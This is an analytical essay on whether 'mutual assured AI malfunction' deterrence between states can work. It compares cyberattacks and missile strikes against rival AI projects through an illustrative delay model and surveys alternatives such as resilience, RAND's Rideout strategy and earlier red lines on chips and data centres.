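Wildeford and Delaney argue in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that the attacker might itself be deterred. The first Trump administration's 2018 nuclear policy allowed for a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack, and China's leaders might prefer risking American dominance to risking nuclear war. Wildeford and Delaney also doubt that China could be confident enough of success to make the threat, since a developer could rebuild its data centres or move the training run elsewhere.

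They compare MAIM with nuclear deterrence, in which each side can see an attack coming, knows who launched it and can almost certainly hit back. Hendrycks and Khoja call this the wrong standard because MAIM relies on preemption and, in their view, can work even if the saboteur can't be identified.

Anonymity protects a saboteur from retaliation. In his chapter of Kreps and colleagues' collection, Karl Mueller agrees that threats of punishment may do little against an attacker who expects to stay hidden, but he adds that attacks small enough to hide may also have limited effects. Anonymity also makes it harder to send a message, because a developer that suspects sabotage does not know whose demands to meet.

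Retaliation in kind may also be a poor deterrent when one side is ahead. Mueller observes that a state losing the race might gladly sacrifice part of its own AI programme to damage the leader's more valuable one. The side that is behind can therefore threaten sabotage more credibly than the leader can threaten to retaliate in kind.

Hendrycks and Khoja also argue that red lines can be vague and still deter. American generals have suggested that they might answer a devastating cyberattack on critical infrastructure with nuclear weapons, and no rival has tested how devastating the attack would have to be. Delaney makes a similar point about Russia, which does not know exactly what its aircraft would have to do before a NATO country shot them down, but would probably be bolder if it knew that no NATO country ever would.

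In both examples, the target is unsure where the line is but has good reason to fear crossing it. A vague threat of a two-month delay would be much less frightening. The American example also supports Wildeford and Delaney's case more than MAIM. If the threat of nuclear weapons has kept hackers away from the American power grid, it might keep them away from American AI projects too.

### A model of the delay

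Suppose a developer is six months ahead of its rival. The rival can launch either four cyberattacks, each with a 30 per cent chance of delaying the project by two months, or one missile strike with a 90 per cent chance of delaying it by twelve months. Suppose also that each cyberattack succeeds or fails independently and that the delays add up. The figures are illustrative.

| | Four cyberattacks | One missile strike |
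|---|---|---|
| Average delay | 4 × 0.3 × 2 = 2.4 months | 0.9 × 12 = 10.8 months |
| Chance of no delay at all | 24% | 10% |
| Chance of wiping out a six-month lead | 8% | 90% |

On average, the cyberattacks leave the developer 3.6 months ahead. They eliminate its lead only if at least three of the four succeed. A successful strike puts the developer six months behind.

The chance of a long delay depends on whether the attacks tend to succeed together, which the average doesn't show. If all four relied on the same hidden flaw, they might all succeed or all fail. The average delay would still be 2.4 months, but the rival would have a 30 per cent chance of causing an eight-month delay, enough to take the lead. A rival that needs to overtake the developer should therefore prefer attacks that share a flaw to four unrelated ones, even though they are more likely to cause no delay at all.

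More attacks would also lengthen the delay. Ten would delay the project by six months on average, and AI could make that many affordable. But Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, ask whether repeated sabotage would stay possible as each side used up its methods and strengthened its defences. If defenders learned enough from each attack to cut the next one's chance of success by a fifth, even an endless series would delay the project by only three months on average.

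The size of the lead matters as much as the length of the delay. Four cyberattacks would have a 76 per cent chance of erasing a two-month lead. Cyberattacks are therefore most useful in a close race. But in a close race neither side can be sure of dominating the other, so the rival has less reason to attack.

### Adding the risk of war

So far, the missile strike looks better in every way, because the model leaves out what the attacker might suffer. Suppose that the four cyberattacks together carry a 0.1 per cent risk of war and the missile strike a 10 per cent risk. Let W be how bad a war would be for the attacker, measured in months of delay to the rival's project. The attacker's average gain is then:

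Cyberattacks: 2.4 − 0.001W

Missile strike: 10.8 − 0.1W

If a war would be as bad as losing 50 months of delay, the missile strike is worth 5.8 months and the cyberattacks 2.35, so the attacker should choose the strike. Cyberattacks become the better choice if a war would be worse than losing about 85 months. Above 108 months, or nine years, the strike is worse for the attacker than doing nothing, but cyberattacks remain worthwhile up to 2,400 months.

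Leaders of a nuclear-armed state would probably think that avoiding war with another nuclear power matters much more than delaying an AI project by nine years. Their rival can reason the same way and conclude that they would hack the project but not bomb it. If the rival thinks the chance of a strike is below 22 per cent, the threatened strike would do it less harm on average than four cyberattacks that it is sure will happen.

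The attacker may therefore be willing to carry out only a threat that is too weak to stop the project. The developer may not believe a threat that is strong enough, because carrying it out would be so dangerous. If sabotage must be at least 83 per cent likely to succeed, as assumed earlier, the four cyberattacks fall far short, with an 8 per cent chance of erasing the lead. The missile strike just meets the threshold, but only if the developer is about 93 per cent sure that the attacker will launch it.

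Hendrycks and Khoja would object to measuring everything in months, because they expect states to fear for their survival. This is a reasonable objection. Suppose a strike would cut a state's chance of being dominated from 80 to 20 per cent but carry a 10 per cent risk of war. The strike would make sense if domination was more than a sixth as bad as the war. A government that expected to be dominated might well launch such a strike, and its rival would have reason to believe the threat.

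But the belief that superintelligence would give one side dominance also makes the developer harder to deter, because it has more to gain by succeeding and more to fear from a rival that succeeds first. Burdette and Demelash, in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, argue that a state might go to war either to secure the advantages of advanced AI for itself or to deny them to someone else. Higher stakes therefore make the threat of a kinetic attack more credible, but not necessarily more effective.

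Escalating gradually might ease the dilemma. Each cyberattack could show the developer that the attacker was serious, which would make the threat of missiles more credible. Delaney thinks this could work better than words, because China has issued many "final warnings" without acting on them. But a developer that survives several cyberattacks may conclude instead that its rival does not want to go further.

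Delaney has estimated how likely the whole process is to work, with China as the saboteur. He puts the chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power at about 70 per cent. If so, he thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that China would delay American AI by at least six months, and then a 60 per cent chance that the United States would back down. Although each step is more likely than not, multiplying them gives only about 25 per cent. His possible attacks range from hacking to assassinations, missiles and even nuclear explosions high above the United States, so the estimate is of little use for judging hacking alone.

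### Acting on bad information

The model also assumes that the attacker knows which project to hit and when. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) describes two ways to get this wrong. American spies might see China stockpiling chips for an ordinary cloud service and mistake it for a bid for superintelligence. Or they might count chips and data centres correctly but miss a new algorithm that matters more. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American officials with a strong AI model that needed much less computing power than they had expected.

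False alarms can easily outnumber real ones. Suppose a country has 20 large AI projects, one of which is a bid for dominance. A rival's spies have a 90 per cent chance of spotting that one, and a 10 per cent chance of wrongly flagging each of the others. On average they will raise 0.9 correct alarms and 1.9 false ones, so an alarm has about a one in three chance of being right. A government might order a cyberattack on those odds, but it would have to be desperate to order an air strike.

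Poor information therefore makes hacking more attractive and missile threats less credible. It also makes both sides nervous. Mazarr and his RAND colleagues warned of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror", in which each side watches the other obsessively and may misread what it sees. They also noted that a developer who reached superintelligence before an attack might be able to prevent it, which would give the rival a reason to attack early.

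Hendrycks and Khoja answer that these dangers come from the race itself, and that inspections and regular talks would reduce them. They are probably right that states would spy on each other and prepare sabotage even if no one had proposed MAIM. But a government that has publicly threatened to attack when a line is crossed is under more pressure to act on a doubtful alarm, because it may look as if it was bluffing if it doesn't.

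Inspections may also be hard to obtain by threat. MIRI points out that the plan is circular, because a state needs inspections to know when to attack but is supposed to win them by threatening to attack. A developer could also move towards the line in steps that are each too small to justify sabotage. An intelligence recursion that took months would leave time to respond, but if it took only weeks, a state would have little hope of using its hackers unless they already had access.

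### If AI projects become hard to hack

Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn in *Against racing to AGI* that better cyber defences could leave MAIM dependent on missiles alone. They think AI could help a leading project fix its own security flaws, and better surveillance could make it harder for rivals to plant insiders.

A war could then start by mistake. In Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's example, a state wrongly believes that its rival is training its most advanced system in a particular data centre, perhaps because the rival has begun to hide its work. The state fires missiles at the data centre to uphold deterrence, which risks nuclear war.

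Deterrence could break down if just one important rival could no longer hack the leader or do enough damage, even if some projects were still insecure. Hendrycks and Khoja themselves suggest that a state with a weak AI industry, such as Russia, might prefer a preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals or stealing their models.

In the model, a developer that cut the success rate of each cyberattack from 30 to 5 per cent would reduce the average delay from 2.4 months to 0.4, but the effect of a missile strike would not change. The rival would then have to choose between threatening cyberattacks, which would be almost worthless, and threatening a missile strike, which could start a war. This could happen just when the danger seemed greatest, because a developer with the most advanced AI would also have the best tools for protecting it.

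Some supporters of MAIM would therefore leave AI projects partly exposed. Delaney lists forgoing the highest level of cybersecurity among the policies for anyone who prefers MAIM to a race. Barnett and Scher say this requires security good enough to stop criminals and terrorists from stealing a model, but weak enough for rival states to see and sabotage the project.

It would be very hard to leave a deliberate weakness in an AI project that only a chosen rival could use. A flaw that China could use might be equally useful to Russia, or to a criminal group with a good AI model, and defenders cannot easily choose who finds it. A company is also unlikely to leave its most valuable property exposed for strategic stability. An agreed way to switch off a data centre might be safer, but each government would have to trust that the other had not secretly disabled the switch.

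### Resilience and restraint

If the threat of sabotage is too weak or too dangerous, states might do better to make sabotage pointless. Mazarr calls his version of this idea "Resilient Equilibrium". The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects. Each would watch the other closely and invest enough to avoid falling decisively behind. Above all, each would spread out and protect its AI infrastructure, and prepare the rest of society for attacks and accidents involving AI.

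Suppose a developer spread its work so widely that a successful missile strike would delay it by three months instead of twelve. The average delay would fall from 10.8 months to 2.7, and few governments would risk a war for that. Mazarr also proposes keeping the ability to retaliate, so that no attacker could expect to go unpunished. That threat would be aimed at states that attack AI projects, whereas under MAIM the threat is aimed at states that build them.

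Mazarr's plan relies on his view that superintelligence will arrive through many small steps, and sooner in some fields than others. If so, no state would face a single moment when it had to attack or be dominated. But if an intelligence recursion turned a small lead into a huge one within months, the state left behind would have only its rival's promise and its own defences to protect it. Delaney doubts that any promise the United States made beforehand could bind it once it was dominant. Hendrycks and Khoja warn that a secretive, heavily fortified race would cause panic, though Mazarr's plan includes some openness to reduce that risk.

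RAND's Rideout strategy rests on a similar idea. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) argues that the United States should prepare to come through the arrival of AGI safely, whoever develops it first. The country would make its AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter an enemy's fast-changing, AI-enabled forces. The strategy does not try to win the race to AGI or slow it down.

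Rideout addresses the fear behind preventive attacks. A state that expects to withstand its rival's new weapons has less reason to destroy the data centres that might produce them. Rideout offers less to a government that mainly fears a developer will lose control of its AI, because the project would continue at full speed.

Wildeford and Delaney describe a harsher option for the United States, in which it would fortify its projects, hide their progress and commit in advance to massive retaliation. They call this risky, but not obviously riskier than MAIM without clear red lines. But hiding progress would make false alarms more likely, and a rival that could neither see nor hack the project might assume the worst.

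Protection is expensive in any of these plans. In Kreps and colleagues' collection, Mueller notes that developers would have to pay for most of it in advance, and that an attacker can look for whatever they left unprotected. He also notes that a state cannot both reassure a rival by staying vulnerable and deter it by becoming invulnerable. Some measures avoid this conflict. For example, getting better at identifying hackers would discourage secret attacks without threatening anyone else's AI.

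### Drawing the line earlier

MIRI would keep deterrence but apply it much sooner. States would draw red lines at producing advanced chips, or at gathering large numbers of them in data centres, instead of waiting for AI systems that can do research on their own. Rivals can see a chip factory or a huge data centre far more easily than they can judge what a model can do.

An earlier line would also give weaker measures time to work. If a project could reach dominance three months after crossing the line, a two-month delay would leave the rival very little time. If the project still needed two years, the rival could prepare a cyberattack carefully, try again if the attack failed, and negotiate in between. The rival could also cut off supplies of chips or the machines that make them. That might delay the project longer than a cyberattack and would carry less risk of war than a missile.

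Barnett and Scher define "breakout time" as the time a developer would need to move secretly from permitted AI to dangerous AI. They argue that sabotage can keep the peace only if rivals can detect a breakout and respond before it is complete. States could lengthen breakout times by dismantling data centres and chip factories, much as the naval powers agreed to scrap warships in 1922. They could also allow more monitoring, as under the Treaty on Open Skies, which let countries fly over each other's territory to check on military activity.

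Limits on chips and data centres would hold back useful AI as well as dangerous AI, and governments would have to accept them before the danger was obvious. The limits might also come too late. Barnett and Scher warn that once AI systems can automate AI research, breakout times may be very short even for a developer with few chips. States might then have to delete their most capable models and go back to weaker ones, and a rival would find it very hard to check that nobody had kept a copy.
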